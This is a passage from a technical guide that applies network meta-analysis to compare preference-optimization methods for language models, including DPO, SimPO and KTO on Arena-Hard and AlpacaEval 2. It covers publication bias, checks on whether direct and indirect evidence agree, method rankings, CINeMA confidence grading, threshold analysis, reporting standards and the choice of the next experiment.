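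Down-weighting keeps every result but adds variance to the arm that tests the authors' own method. An extra standard deviation of 0.2 would raise that arm's standard error from 0.12 to 0.23. This treats the bias as equally likely to go either way, so papers that introduce a method have less influence, but any average bias in favor of their own methods remains. If every paper on a method comes from its inventors, down-weighting widens the interval but leaves the estimate just as inflated.

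### Results that nobody reports

Selective publication can bias results even when authors tune every method equally. Suppose that many teams invent methods that are only as good as DPO, and each team measures its method's lead over DPO with a standard error of 0.10. If they publish only the methods that beat DPO in their tests, the average published lead will be 0.08. If they publish only those with a significant lead, it will be 0.23. The bias term can account for this if neutral teams later test the same methods, but the analysis will still omit methods that lost to DPO and were never published.

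Authors can also be selective within a paper by leaving out a benchmark or a strong competing method. In *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) checked 121 supervised learning papers from a leading 2017 machine learning conference. Only 55% reported a state-of-the-art baseline, and 3% reported a formal statistical comparison. Those papers predate modern alignment methods, and a missing baseline doesn't prove that anyone hid a bad result, but the figures show how free authors were to choose which comparisons to report.

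Medical reviewers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its standard error. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, and a gap on the unfavorable side suggests that some went unpublished. A network mixes comparisons with different averages, so a comparison-adjusted funnel plot subtracts from each effect the average for its comparison. The analyst must also define all effects in a consistent direction, such as newer method minus older, because otherwise biases in opposite directions cancel out in the plot.

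This plot will rarely work for alignment papers. It relies on selection affecting imprecise studies most, but papers that use the same benchmark have similar standard errors. In the four-method network, SimPO's three leads over DPO differ from their average by 0.15, 0.03 and −0.18. All three have a standard error of about 0.17, so they would sit on one horizontal line. A comparison that only one paper made always lands at zero. Marking each paper's own method on the plot, or putting the number of settings tried on the vertical axis, would be more useful.

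A selection model deals with missing studies more directly by describing how the chance of publication depends on the result. If $w(y)$ is the relative chance that a paper with measured effect $y$ gets published, and $f(y \mid d)$ is the usual normal distribution of $y$ around the true effect $d$, the distribution of published effects is

$$f_{\text{pub}}(y \mid d) = \frac{w(y)\,f(y \mid d)}{\int w(u)\,f(u \mid d)\,du}$$

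The simplest version sets $w$ to 1 when the new method wins and to a smaller number $a$ when it loses. With $a$ = 1 there is no selection, and with $a$ = 0 losing methods never appear. The analyst can't estimate $a$ from a few papers, because it depends on unreported results. A better approach is to fit the model with several values of $a$, such as 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and report how much the estimates change.

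Omitted competing methods need a different correction. Transitivity requires that a paper leave out a method for reasons unrelated to how well it would have performed, which is doubtful if a paper omits SimPO although its authors had the code and a suitable checkpoint. The analyst can add a hypothetical SimPO arm that beats the paper's own method by 0.2, give it a realistic standard error and refit the network. If the paper's method no longer leads SimPO, its lead depended on that assumption.

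## Checking whether direct and indirect evidence agree

Network meta-analysis assumes that effects add up across comparisons. The analyst can test this assumption when a network contains both a direct and an indirect estimate of the same effect. Statisticians call a disagreement between the two estimates "inconsistency" or "incoherence".

### The basic test

The simplest test divides the difference between the two estimates by its standard error. In the invented triangle, the direct estimate of C over B was 0.10 (SE 0.15) and the indirect estimate was −0.20 (SE 0.18):

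$$\frac{0.10 - (-0.20)}{\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.18^2}} = \frac{0.30}{0.23} = 1.28$$

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be significant at the 5% level, so this test finds no conflict, but it doesn't rule one out. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.16 to 0.76, and 0.76 is larger than any effect in the triangle. If the true gap were 0.30, the test would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

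The test also can't show which paper causes the disagreement. If we take B over A as the direct comparison, the direct estimate is 0.50 and the indirect estimate is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, which leaves the same gap of 0.30. As *A Path‐Based Approach for Detecting and Assessing Inconsistency in Network Meta‐Analysis* explains, the gap is a property of the whole loop.

### Loops that agree by arithmetic

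The basic test requires the three sides of the triangle to come from separate studies. Most alignment papers test many methods at once, and the effects within one paper always add up. The table shows this for three methods on Arena-Hard, starting from Llama-3-Base. The second row changes Meng and colleagues' DPO score from 15.9% to 51.9% to imitate a typing error.

| Source | DPO over SFT | SimPO over DPO | Sum of the two | SimPO over SFT |
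|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.48 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| The same, with the typing error | 3.45 | −1.26 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Yuan and colleagues | no SFT score | 0.37 | | no SFT score |

The error makes two of the three effects badly wrong, but the loop still closes exactly because each effect is a difference between two of the same three numbers. Detecting the mistake therefore requires a result from another paper. Yuan and colleagues report 0.37, which is close to the correct value of 0.48 and far from the erroneous −1.26.

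Meng and colleagues' ten methods form 120 triangles on each checkpoint, and the direct and indirect comparisons in every triangle must agree because they are calculated from the same scores. A network built from a few large tables like this can look consistent even if nobody has tested its consistency. In medicine, Donegan, Williamson and colleagues (2010), in *Indirect Comparisons*, found that 9 of 12 reviews containing three-arm trials analyzed those trials incorrectly. One of the errors they looked for was entering a single trial as if it were two, which for an alignment paper could mean comparing the paper with itself.

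Higgins, Jackson and colleagues (2012), in *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis*, call the set of treatments in a study its design. If two papers with the same design disagree, that is ordinary heterogeneity. Inconsistency can appear only between papers with different designs. In a connected network with $T$ methods, where design $g$ has $m_g$ arms, the number of independent ways to disagree is

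$$\sum_g (m_g - 1) - (T - 1)$$

Meng and colleagues' ten methods alone give 9 − 9 = 0 ways for direct and indirect evidence to disagree. Including all four of their checkpoints keeps the count at zero because each has the same design. The four-method network has three designs, with four, three and three arms, so there are 3 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 4 ways for the evidence to disagree.

### Splitting one comparison

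Node-splitting extends the basic test to larger networks. The analyst picks one comparison, estimates it from the studies that made it directly, estimates it again from the rest of the network, and compares the two estimates. This assumes the rest of the network is consistent.

In the four-method network, Meng and colleagues' direct estimate for KTO over SFT is 1.43, with a standard error of 0.17. If their whole paper counts as direct evidence, the other two papers supply the indirect estimate through DPO and SimPO. KTO is 0.47 below the average of DPO and SimPO in Yuan and colleagues' results, and that average is 2.25 above SFT in Gorbatovski and colleagues' results. The indirect estimate is therefore 1.78, with a standard error of 0.21. The direct and indirect estimates differ by 0.35, with a standard error of 0.27, which gives a test value of 1.3. Again there is no clear conflict, but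 the interval for the difference, from −0.17 to 0.88, is too wide to be reassuring. The test also treats the papers as independent, although Yuan and colleagues reused some of Meng and colleagues' checkpoints.

Multi-arm papers make it harder to choose which comparisons to split. Suppose one paper tests X, Y and Z, a second tests only X and Y, and a third tests only X and Z. If the smaller papers disagree with the larger one, the cause could be either heterogeneity or inconsistency, depending on how one labels it. *Automated generation of node‐splitting models for assessment of inconsistency in network meta‐analysis* recommends testing such loops anyway, because the test can reveal something that checking heterogeneity alone would miss.

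Node-splitting can also miss a conflict when indirect routes disagree with each other. In an example from *A Path-Based Approach*, the direct estimate is 2, one indirect route gives 1 and another gives 3. If the two routes are equally precise, they average to 2, which matches the direct estimate, so node-splitting detects no conflict.

### Testing the whole network

The design-by-treatment interaction model looks for all possible conflicts at once. It lets the effect of each method depend on which other methods the paper tested. For method $J$ against the reference method $A$ in paper $i$, which has design $g$, the true effect is

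$$\delta_{i,AJ} = d_{AJ} + u_{i,AJ} + \omega_{g,AJ}$$

Here $u$ is the heterogeneity among papers with the same design, and $\omega$ is the shift associated with the design. The null hypothesis of the global test is that every $\omega$ is zero. The set of methods in a paper wouldn't normally change an effect by itself, so in the model it stands in for features that do, such as the paper's age or its checkpoints. If those features vary among papers with the same design but not between designs, the test won't detect their effects.

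Jackson, Boddington and White (2015) prove in *The design‐by‐treatment interaction model* that this model contains every possible model of inconsistency in loops. An analyst therefore doesn't have to decide in advance where a conflict might be. However, the test has less power because it covers many possible conflicts at once.

For the four-method network, the test statistic is the sum of squared distances between the observed log odds and the fitted ones, divided by the variance of an arm. It is 4.2, and chance alone would produce 4 on average, so the p-value is 0.38. However, each design has only one paper, so the data can't separate $u$ from $\omega$. If the test had found a conflict, the data wouldn't have shown whether it came from the designs or from ordinary variation between papers.

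### How often medical networks conflict

In *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions*, Song, Xiong and colleagues (2011) checked 112 medical networks in which two treatments could be compared both directly and through a third. The two estimates differed significantly in 16 of them, or 14%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. An earlier study had found 3 conflicts in 44 comparisons. Of the 39 direct comparisons that were significant on their own, 14 were no longer significant once the indirect evidence was added.

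Ten years later, *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics* (Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues, 2021) applied the design-by-treatment model to 201 networks. The model also detected inconsistency in 14% of them at the 5% significance level, and in 20% at the 10% level. Assuming that the test detects between 50% and 80% of real conflicts, the paper estimates that 12% to 20% of the networks were truly inconsistent.

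It is hard to say which end of that range is the better guide for alignment. Song and colleagues found conflicts more often when there were few trials and when outcomes depended on someone's judgment, and both conditions hold in networks of win rates. But Veroniki and colleagues found no clear association with the type of outcome, and the frequency of conflicts in medicine may not carry over to alignment research, which has different sources of bias.

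Because these tests have low power, a non-significant result is weak evidence that direct and indirect estimates agree. In an example from Chaimani and colleagues, a network of treatments to prevent strokes and other vascular events, node-splitting found no significant conflict in any of seven comparisons. For one comparison, the direct effect was −0.45 and the gap between direct and indirect estimates was −0.14, with a standard error of 0.13. The interval for that gap reaches −0.39, almost as large as the direct effect. Chaimani and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to check whether the interval includes gaps that would matter in practice, instead of looking only at the p-value.

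*Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate* (Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a careful comparison of the studies can predict where direct and indirect estimates conflict. Two assessors scored the similarity of the trials in 94 Cochrane reviews from 1 to 5, without knowing the results of the indirect comparisons. The scores had no association with the size of the conflicts.

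The most striking case compared two rosacea treatments, azelaic acid and metronidazole. The only direct trial favored azelaic acid, with an odds ratio of 0.55, while six placebo-controlled trials favored metronidazole, with an indirect odds ratio of 2.68. Both results were significant. Yet the similarity score was 3.85, almost exactly the median for all the reviews. Xiong and colleagues looked again and noticed that 48% of placebo patients in the azelaic acid trials had the outcome, compared with 74% in the metronidazole trials. The manufacturer of a new azelaic acid gel had also funded the direct trial.

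The assessors had only two or three days per review and were not specialists in each disease, so experts might do better. But an average over many features can easily hide the one that matters. For alignment papers, this is a reason to use the table of possible modifiers to look for specific differences between papers, rather than to reduce it to a score for certifying the network.

### A real check on SimPO and DPO

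All three papers in the four-method network tested both SimPO and DPO. Song and colleagues used three-arm trials only as direct evidence. Under a similar rule, this network provides three direct estimates of SimPO's lead over DPO and no indirect estimate to compare with them.

An analyst could create a loop by discarding arms. Subtracting DPO's gain over SFT in Gorbatovski and colleagues' results from SimPO's gain in Meng and colleagues' results gives an indirect estimate of 2.19 − 2.17 = 0.02 in SimPO's favor. Using SimPO's gain from Gorbatovski and colleagues and DPO's from Meng and colleagues instead gives 2.33 − 1.71 = 0.62. Yuan and colleagues' direct estimate of 0.37 lies between the two. Neither version is a fair test of agreement, because the indirect estimate depends so heavily on which arms the analyst discards.

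Many newer papers don't help, because they also test both methods. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) both do this, and each promotes its own variant. Others reuse existing models. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) generated its baselines' answers with the models that Meng and colleagues released, so it measured the same training runs again. *ConfPO* retrained SimPO but took its other baselines from the same release.

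The closest thing to a real loop links SimPO and DPO through the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct checkpoint, with the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 as the outcome. Li and Xu trained SimPO from this checkpoint without rerunning DPO, and Sun and colleagues trained DPO from it in their study of preference data. The direct estimates come from four papers that promote their own methods.

| Evidence | Win rates | Effect (log odds ratio) |
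|---|---|---|
| SimPO over the checkpoint, Li and Xu | 51.9% and 26.0% | 1.12 |
| DPO over the checkpoint, Sun and colleagues | 34.0% and 24.6% | 0.46 |
| SimPO over DPO, indirect | | 0.67 |
| SimPO over DPO, Meng and colleagues | 44.7% and 40.3% | 0.18 |
| SimPO over DPO, Wu and colleagues | 43.8% and 40.2% | 0.15 |
| SimPO over DPO, Yuan and colleagues | | 0.21 |
| SimPO over DPO, *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization* | 44.0% and 41.8% | 0.09 |

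The direct estimates average 0.16, so the gap is 0.51. If each trained model has a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds and the papers are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 0.23. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives 2.2, which is statistically significant.

This gap probably comes more from the preference data than from SimPO and DPO themselves. Li and Xu used pairs labelled by ArmoRM, while Sun and colleagues built their own pairs. When Meng and colleagues switched from PairRM to ArmoRM labels, DPO's gain over the checkpoint rose by 0.32 and SimPO's by 0.36. A difference of that size between the two sides would account for most of the gap. Li and Xu also copied the checkpoint's 26.0% from Meng and colleagues, so SimPO's gain isn't strictly a within-study effect. The direct estimates are more trustworthy here.

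The loop would be largely fixed if a separate team trained DPO from the same checkpoint on the ArmoRM pairs, then scored both models with the usual judge. Li and Xu would also need to score the untrained checkpoint themselves. Meng and colleagues found SimPO 0.22 ahead of DPO with ArmoRM labels, so if effects add across comparisons, the new DPO model should gain about 0.90 over the checkpoint and win about 46% of the time.

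Training both SimPO and DPO would be more useful for choosing between them. The loop is valuable because it would test whether chaining comparisons works at all in this literature. An analyst needs to know that before trusting an estimate for two methods that nobody has compared directly.

### What to do about a conflict

The first step is to go back to the papers, because a conflict may only be an extraction error. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization* lists a raw win rate of 70.40% and a length-controlled win rate of 66.90% for DPO on Gemma 2. Wu and colleagues had earlier reported the same two numbers the other way round, so the later paper seems to have copied the scores and swapped the columns. SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO is 0.30 as printed, but 0.13 after swapping the columns back, which is close to the 0.10 in Wu and colleagues' results.

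The next thing to check is how each paper scores answers. On GSM8K with a 7B Qwen 2.5 model, Gorbatovski and colleagues report 78.9% for SimPO and 83.0% for DPO, which puts SimPO 4 points behind. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports SimPO 2 points ahead under strict scoring but 4 points behind under lenient scoring, so the two studies agree only when the lenient scores are used. That agreement could still be a coincidence, since the studies started from different checkpoints and trained on different data.

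If the numbers are right and the scoring matches, the analyst should look for an effect modifier, and the judge is an obvious candidate. Qu and colleagues took the preference-trained models that Meng and colleagues released for Llama-3-Base and scored them again on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge. All of them scored below the SFT model, and their order changed. In the original results, every preference method in the four-method network scored far above SFT. A network that mixed the two judges would therefore contain a large conflict even though the models were identical. The reversal is surprising enough that someone should repeat the evaluation and check the generated answers before blaming the judge alone.

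Wang and colleagues attribute differences in the performance of DPO and SimPO to the version of GPT used to score the answers. This explanation is plausible but needs testing, which could be done at little cost by scoring one set of answers with both versions.

When a modifier explains the conflict, the analyst can split the network by that modifier, for example into one network per judge or per source of preference labels. Each smaller network will have fewer papers and may lose some connections. The analyst should apply the split to every paper, because removing only the paper behind the conflict would make the network look consistent without making it more accurate.

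When a conflict can't be explained, *A design-by-treatment interaction model for network meta-analysis with random inconsistency effects* (Jackson, Barrett and colleagues, 2014) offers a way to keep a single estimate. It treats the design shifts as random draws from a common distribution, so that unexplained conflict adds to the uncertainty. Higgins and colleagues prefer to estimate each shift separately. They find a common distribution implausible because some conflicts are more likely than others, and they point out that a network often has too few shifts to estimate their spread. That second objection is serious for alignment networks, which may have only three or four designs.

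With so few designs, it is usually better to report the direct and indirect estimates separately and explain which one better matches the reader's checkpoint, data and judge. Combining them can hide a disagreement, as it does in the rosacea trials. Weighting the two odds ratios by their precision gives 0.94, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.41. That suggests the treatments are about equally good, although the direct trial and the indirect comparison each found a clear difference, in opposite directions.

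## Ranking methods and stating how far to trust the result

People choosing an alignment method usually want a ranked list. A network meta-analysis can produce one, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart the methods are or how good the evidence is. Analysts should therefore publish the estimated effects alongside any ranking and grade their confidence in each estimate.

### A table of every comparison

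The basic output is a league table, which gives the effect for every pair of methods with its 95% interval. The table below covers the four-method network on Arena-Hard, with methods ordered from weakest to strongest. Each cell gives the stronger method's lead over the weaker one in log odds. Network estimates are below the diagonal, and direct estimates, which use only papers that tested both methods, are above it.

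| | SFT | KTO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SFT** | | 1.43 (1.10 to 1.76) | 1.94 (1.71 to 2.18) | 2.26 (2.02 to 2.50) |
| **KTO** | 1.57 (1.32 to 1.83) | | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.52) | 0.70 (0.47 to 0.94) |
| **DPO** | 1.93 (1.70 to 2.15) | 0.35 (0.13 to 0.57) | | 0.33 (0.14 to 0.53) |
| **SimPO** | 2.26 (2.04 to 2.48) | 0.69 (0.46 to 0.91) | 0.33 (0.14 to 0.53) | |

Comparing the two halves shows that indirect evidence raised KTO's lead over SFT and narrowed the interval by about a quarter. It did not change SimPO's lead over DPO, because all three papers tested both methods.

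### Three ranking statistics

Bayesian software draws thousands of sets of effects that are plausible given the data, and the analyst can rank the methods in each draw. In an example from *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, treatment A comes first in 5,000 of 10,000 draws, so its probability of being best is 0.5.

The surface under the cumulative ranking curve (SUCRA) uses all the ranks instead of only the first. With $n$ methods, and $F(i,r)$ for the probability that method $i$ ranks $r$-th or better,

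$$\text{SUCRA}(i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n-1} F(i,r) = \frac{n - \text{average rank of } i}{n-1}$$

A method that always comes first scores 1, and one that always comes last scores 0. Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, introduced the P-score, which gives nearly the same number without simulation. It needs only the estimated effects and the standard error $s_{ij}$ of each difference:

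$$\text{P-score}(i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat d_i - \hat d_j}{s_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so each term measures how certain it is that method $i$ beats method $j$.

In the four-method network, the P-scores are 1.00 for SimPO, 0.67 for DPO, 0.33 for KTO and 0.00 for SFT. These scores are evenly spaced, although KTO's lead over SFT is more than four times DPO's lead over KTO. The scores also depend on which methods the analyst includes. Dropping SFT from the ranking would lower DPO's score from 0.67 to 0.50 without any new evidence about DPO.

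### When the likeliest winner is barely studied

Suppose an analyst has estimated the effects of three methods over SFT. Several papers tested A and B, so their effects have standard errors of 0.10. The only evidence on C is one test with about 20 prompts, which gives a standard error of 0.60. Treating the three estimates as independent gives these results:

| Method | Effect over SFT | 95% interval | Best | Second | Worst | SUCRA |
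|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 38% | 45% | 17% | 0.60 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.45 |
| C | 0.40 | −0.78 to 1.58 | 41% | 8% | 51% | 0.45 |

C has the lowest estimated effect but the highest probability of being best, at 41%. It is also the most likely to be worst, because its effect is so uncertain that it usually ranks first or last. A team that trained with C because of the 41% would accept a lower expected gain than A offers and a real chance of making its model worse, so the 41% is a better reason to test C again than to train with it.

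SUCRA sensibly ranks A first, but it gives B and C the same score. Readers can tell only from the intervals that B almost certainly helps and that it is unclear whether C does.

Rücker and Schwarzer found a milder case in real data on diabetes drugs. Pioglitazone and metformin had almost identical estimated effects, but pioglitazone's was less precise. Pioglitazone had a 23% probability of being best, against 15% for metformin, but SUCRA ranked metformin very slightly higher. They conclude that neither SUCRA nor the P-score has a major advantage over looking at the intervals. Chaimani and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the probability of being best alone, and recommend presenting effects and ranks together.

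Each outcome also needs its own ranking, because the order of methods can change from one outcome to another. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* reports that, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO has a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO but a lower raw win rate.

### Grading confidence with CINeMA

Intervals and ranks don't account for flaws in the papers behind them. Medical reviewers commonly use a system called GRADE to rate trust in a result as high, moderate, low or very low. Nikolakopoulou, Higgins and colleagues (2020) adapted GRADE to network meta-analysis in *CINeMA* and built a free web application for it. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of published network meta-analyses included an assessment of how credible their conclusions were.

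Reviewers using CINeMA judge each estimate on six domains. They record no concerns, some concerns or major concerns for five of them, and mark the sixth, reporting bias, as suspected or undetected. For within-study bias and indirectness, they first rate each study and then need to know how much each one contributed to the estimate.

In a triangle of three equally precise direct estimates, the network estimate for one side gives a weight of two-thirds to the direct evidence and one-third to the route through the third treatment. Salanti, Del Giovane and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the Quality of Evidence from a Network Meta-Analysis*, rescale the weights of the three sides to contributions of 50%, 25% and 25%. For KTO over SFT in the four-method network, the calculation is

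$$0.6 \times 1.43 + 0.4 \times 1.78 = 1.57$$

The 1.43 comes from Meng and colleagues, and the 1.78 comes from a chain through two papers, one by Yuan and colleagues and one by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Meng and colleagues' paper contributes 60%, and splitting the chain's 40% equally gives the other two papers 20% each. Reviewers then weight each paper's ratings by these shares.

CINeMA uses one risk-of-bias rating per study. Alignment papers probably need one per comparison, because Meng and colleagues, who proposed SimPO, have a stake in whether SimPO beats DPO but not in whether KTO beats SFT.

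### Grading SimPO against DPO

Suppose we want to know whether SimPO makes an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model more helpful than DPO does, as measured on Arena-Hard. CINeMA requires a range of equivalence, which covers differences too small to affect the choice of method. In this example, the range is −0.10 to 0.10 in log odds, or about 1.6 percentage points either way at a win rate of 20%.

| Domain | Question to ask of alignment papers | SimPO over DPO |
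|---|---|---|
| Within-study bias | Did both methods get the same data and equal tuning, from people with no stake in the result? | Some concerns |
| Reporting bias | Could unfavorable results be missing? | Suspected |
| Indirectness | Do the checkpoint, data and judge match the reader's situation? | Some concerns |
| Imprecision | Does the interval include differences that would change the choice? | No concerns |
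| Heterogeneity | Could the choice be different in a new setting? | Some concerns |
| Incoherence | Do direct and indirect estimates agree? | Some concerns |

**Within-study bias.** Each of the three papers contributes a third of the estimate. Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO, so their paper is at high risk of bias. Yuan and colleagues have no stake in SimPO but reused some of Meng and colleagues' checkpoints, which suggests a moderate risk. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods themselves, so their risk is low. If high, moderate and low risk are scored as 1, 0 and −1, as in one of Nikolakopoulou and colleagues' examples, the weighted average is zero, which is worse than the −0.20 that meant some concerns in that example.

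**Reporting bias.** Alignment research has no tradition of registering experiments in advance, so nobody can check which results went unpublished. Published results can also be hard to find when they are unfavorable. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a paper about training on weak preference data, reports in an appendix that SimPO averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks and DPO 63.4, even after a search over SimPO's settings. One benchmark accounts for 70% of that gap. A search for papers about SimPO could easily miss these scores, although they can't enter an Arena-Hard network.

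**Indirectness** is a concern because of the judge. The checkpoints and data fit the question, but Qu and colleagues found a different ranking when they rescored Meng and colleagues' models with GPT-4.1.

**Imprecision.** The interval from 0.14 to 0.53 lies entirely on SimPO's side of zero, which meets CINeMA's rule for no concerns.

**Heterogeneity.** Reviewers check whether the prediction interval leads to a different conclusion from the confidence interval. With the estimated $\tau$ of zero, the two intervals are the same. Three papers are too few to rule out a $\tau$ of 0.2, which would be a major concern because the prediction interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.83, past both ends of the range of equivalence. The rating of "some concerns" is a compromise between these two cases. Medical reviewers can look up how much effects typically vary across studies of a similar outcome, but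 no one has compiled those figures for alignment.

**Incoherence.** Every paper tested both methods, so there is no separate indirect estimate. CINeMA then uses the test of the whole network, and the p-value of 0.38 gives a rating of "no concerns". That rating seems too generous, because each design has only one paper and the AlpacaEval 2 loop for the same two methods showed a significant conflict.

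Reviewers can start at high confidence and subtract one level for each domain with some concerns and two for each with major concerns. Applying this rule mechanically would reduce confidence in the estimate to very low, but Nikolakopoulou and colleagues warn against subtracting twice for related problems. The first two domains both reflect what authors have to gain, so reviewers can subtract one level for the two together. They can subtract one more for indirectness, heterogeneity and incoherence together, because all three reflect differences between settings. Confidence in SimPO's lead is then low, although the certainty that SimPO beats DPO is above 99.9% in the P-score calculation.

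Another reviewer could reasonably choose a different grade. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues expect only modest agreement between reviewers, so they ask reviewers to set explicit criteria in the protocol.

### How wrong would a paper have to be?

A grade of "low" doesn't tell a team whether the likely errors are big enough to change its choice. Threshold analysis does, by calculating how far a result would have to move before a different method came out on top. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, derive the formula. If the recommended method leads a rival by $\hat d$, and that lead changes by $h$ for each unit of change in one paper's result, the threshold is

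$$-\frac{\hat d}{h} = -\frac{0.33}{1/3} = -1.0$$

The numbers apply to SimPO's lead over DPO and to any one of the three papers. This matches the earlier bias adjustment, in which Meng and colleagues' result would have had to be biased toward SimPO by 1.0 to eliminate its lead. Their true result would then be about −0.52, far outside the 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.81 around the 0.48 they measured.

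The choice of SimPO is less robust to an error that all the papers share. If the judge favored SimPO's style, all three results would move together, so $h$ would be 1 and the threshold would be only −0.33. For a team that would switch from DPO only for a lead of at least 0.10, a shared bias of 0.23 would be enough to change the decision.

Chains are even more fragile. UIDPO's estimated lead of 0.10 over DPO came from two links, each with an $h$ of 1 or −1, so an error of 0.10 in either link could erase that lead.

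Nikolakopoulou and colleagues object that threshold analysis looks only at the impact of bias and doesn't explicitly address heterogeneity, indirectness or incoherence. Using both methods seems best, because the grades identify likely problems and the thresholds show which of them matter.

### What to report

Readers can check these judgments only if the analysis describes its inputs. *The Quality of Reporting Methods and Results in Network Meta-Analyses* (Hutton, Salanti and colleagues, 2014) summarizes a review of 121 medical networks, in which 73% didn't report the electronic search, 50% gave no information on assessing risk of bias and 66% didn't explicitly mention the similarity assumption. Since 2015, PRISMA, a set of reporting guidelines for systematic reviews, has had a 32-item checklist for network meta-analysis as an extension.

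*Updating the PRISMA reporting guideline for network meta-analysis*, part of a revision now under way, covers 61 studies and proposes 37 additional items for a survey of experts. It finds that published network meta-analyses often failed to define their nodes in advance, specify their statistical methods or address competing interests. These steps matter for alignment papers too.

The checklist assumes that the studies are clinical trials. An analyst could adapt its main topics like this:

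| Topic | What to add for alignment methods |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Primary outcome, node definitions and range of equivalence, with a date before extraction began |
| Treatments | Loss function, training stages and reference model; for best-of-N, also N and the reward model |
| Study characteristics | Hash of the starting checkpoint, version of the preference data, source of its labels |
| Outcome | Dated version of the judge, its prompt, the opponent and the decoding settings |
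| Risk of bias | Who introduced each method, how many settings they tried, and on which prompts they chose among them |
| Precision | Number of training seeds, and any imputed variances or correlations |
| Data sources | Origin of every score, including copied rows and reused checkpoints |
| Results | League table, heterogeneity, prediction intervals, consistency checks and code |

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight in a model's file would change its hash. Readers can tell by comparing hashes whether two papers that both name "Llama-3-8B-SFT" used the same model.

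Software can help enforce some of this. NMAstudio, a web application described in *NMAstudio 2.0* (Yu, Metelli and colleagues, 2026), displays a warning on the results page if users supply no protocol, risk-of-bias ratings or possible effect modifiers. *Risk of Bias in Network Meta-Analysis (RoB NMA) tool* (Lunny, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate instrument for judging biases in how reviewers conducted, analyzed and interpreted a finished analysis.

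### Synthesis or a new experiment

Instead of combining results from earlier papers, a team could run the methods itself, with the checkpoint, data, judge and tuning budget held fixed. This would remove most of the problems that the CINeMA grades cover, but the experiment would include only the settings that the team had the resources to test.

Synthesis isn't always cheaper than running new experiments. All the runs in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* together took about 235 GPU-hours, or some $700 at $3 an hour. That may well be less than the staff cost of extracting data from 100 papers by hand. But at the same price, Gorbatovski and colleagues' 651 GPU-days would cost about $47,000.

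The better choice depends on where the team will use the answer. Suppose effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and ignore bias and measurement error. An average over $k$ settings predicts the effect in a new one with a typical error of

$$\tau\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.2, a team that predicts results in its own setting from one perfect experiment in another setting has an error of 0.28. A synthesis of ten settings reduces this to 0.21, and an experiment on the team's own checkpoint and data avoids it. A team with one model to train should therefore run its own experiment if it can, while someone writing general advice has more reason to synthesize studies.

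### Choosing the next comparison

Researchers can also use a synthesis to decide which experiment to run next. Salanti, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues (2018), in *Planning a future randomized clinical trial based on a network*, distinguish the comparison researchers want to know about from the one they test. In their example of two arthritis treatments, a new trial needs 280 patients to reach 80% power when analyzed together with the existing network, but 1,084 when analyzed alone.

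Let $V_T$ be the current variance of the target effect, $V_X$ the current variance of the effect to be tested, $C$ the covariance of the two estimates and $v$ the variance of the new result. After the experiment, the target's variance is

$$V_T - \frac{C^2}{V_X + v}$$

KTO's lead over SFT has the widest interval in the four-method network. Its variance is 1.2 in units of one arm's variance, and a new experiment with two equally precise arms has a $v$ of 2. Testing KTO against SFT directly would reduce the variance to $1.2 - 1.2^2/(1.2 + 2) = 0.75$. The same formula gives the other options:

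| New experiment | Variance of KTO over SFT | SE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 0.131 |
| KTO against SFT | 0.75 | 0.104 |
| KTO against DPO or SimPO | 1.08 | 0.124 |
| SFT against DPO or SimPO | 1.08 | 0.124 |
| SimPO against DPO | 1.20 | 0.131 |

Authors keep publishing comparisons of SimPO with DPO, but another one would add nothing to the network's evidence on KTO against SFT. Testing KTO directly against SFT also takes little compute, because the SFT arm needs no further training.

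The widest interval isn't always the most useful one to narrow, though. KTO clearly beats SFT, so a somewhat more precise estimate would change few decisions. A team choosing between SimPO and DPO would learn more from another direct test of those two methods. If effects didn't vary between papers, a fourth such test of the same precision would lower the standard error of that comparison from 0.098 to 0.085.

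If effects do vary between settings, precision can't exceed the number of studies divided by $\tau^2$, as Salanti and colleagues point out. With a $\tau$ of 0.2 and four papers, the standard error can't fall below 0.10, however many prompts and seeds the fourth team uses. Salanti and colleagues also suggest that when researchers understand why effects vary, several smaller trials in different groups of patients may be more powerful than one large trial. For SimPO and DPO, that would mean short training runs from several checkpoints, with the same judge throughout.
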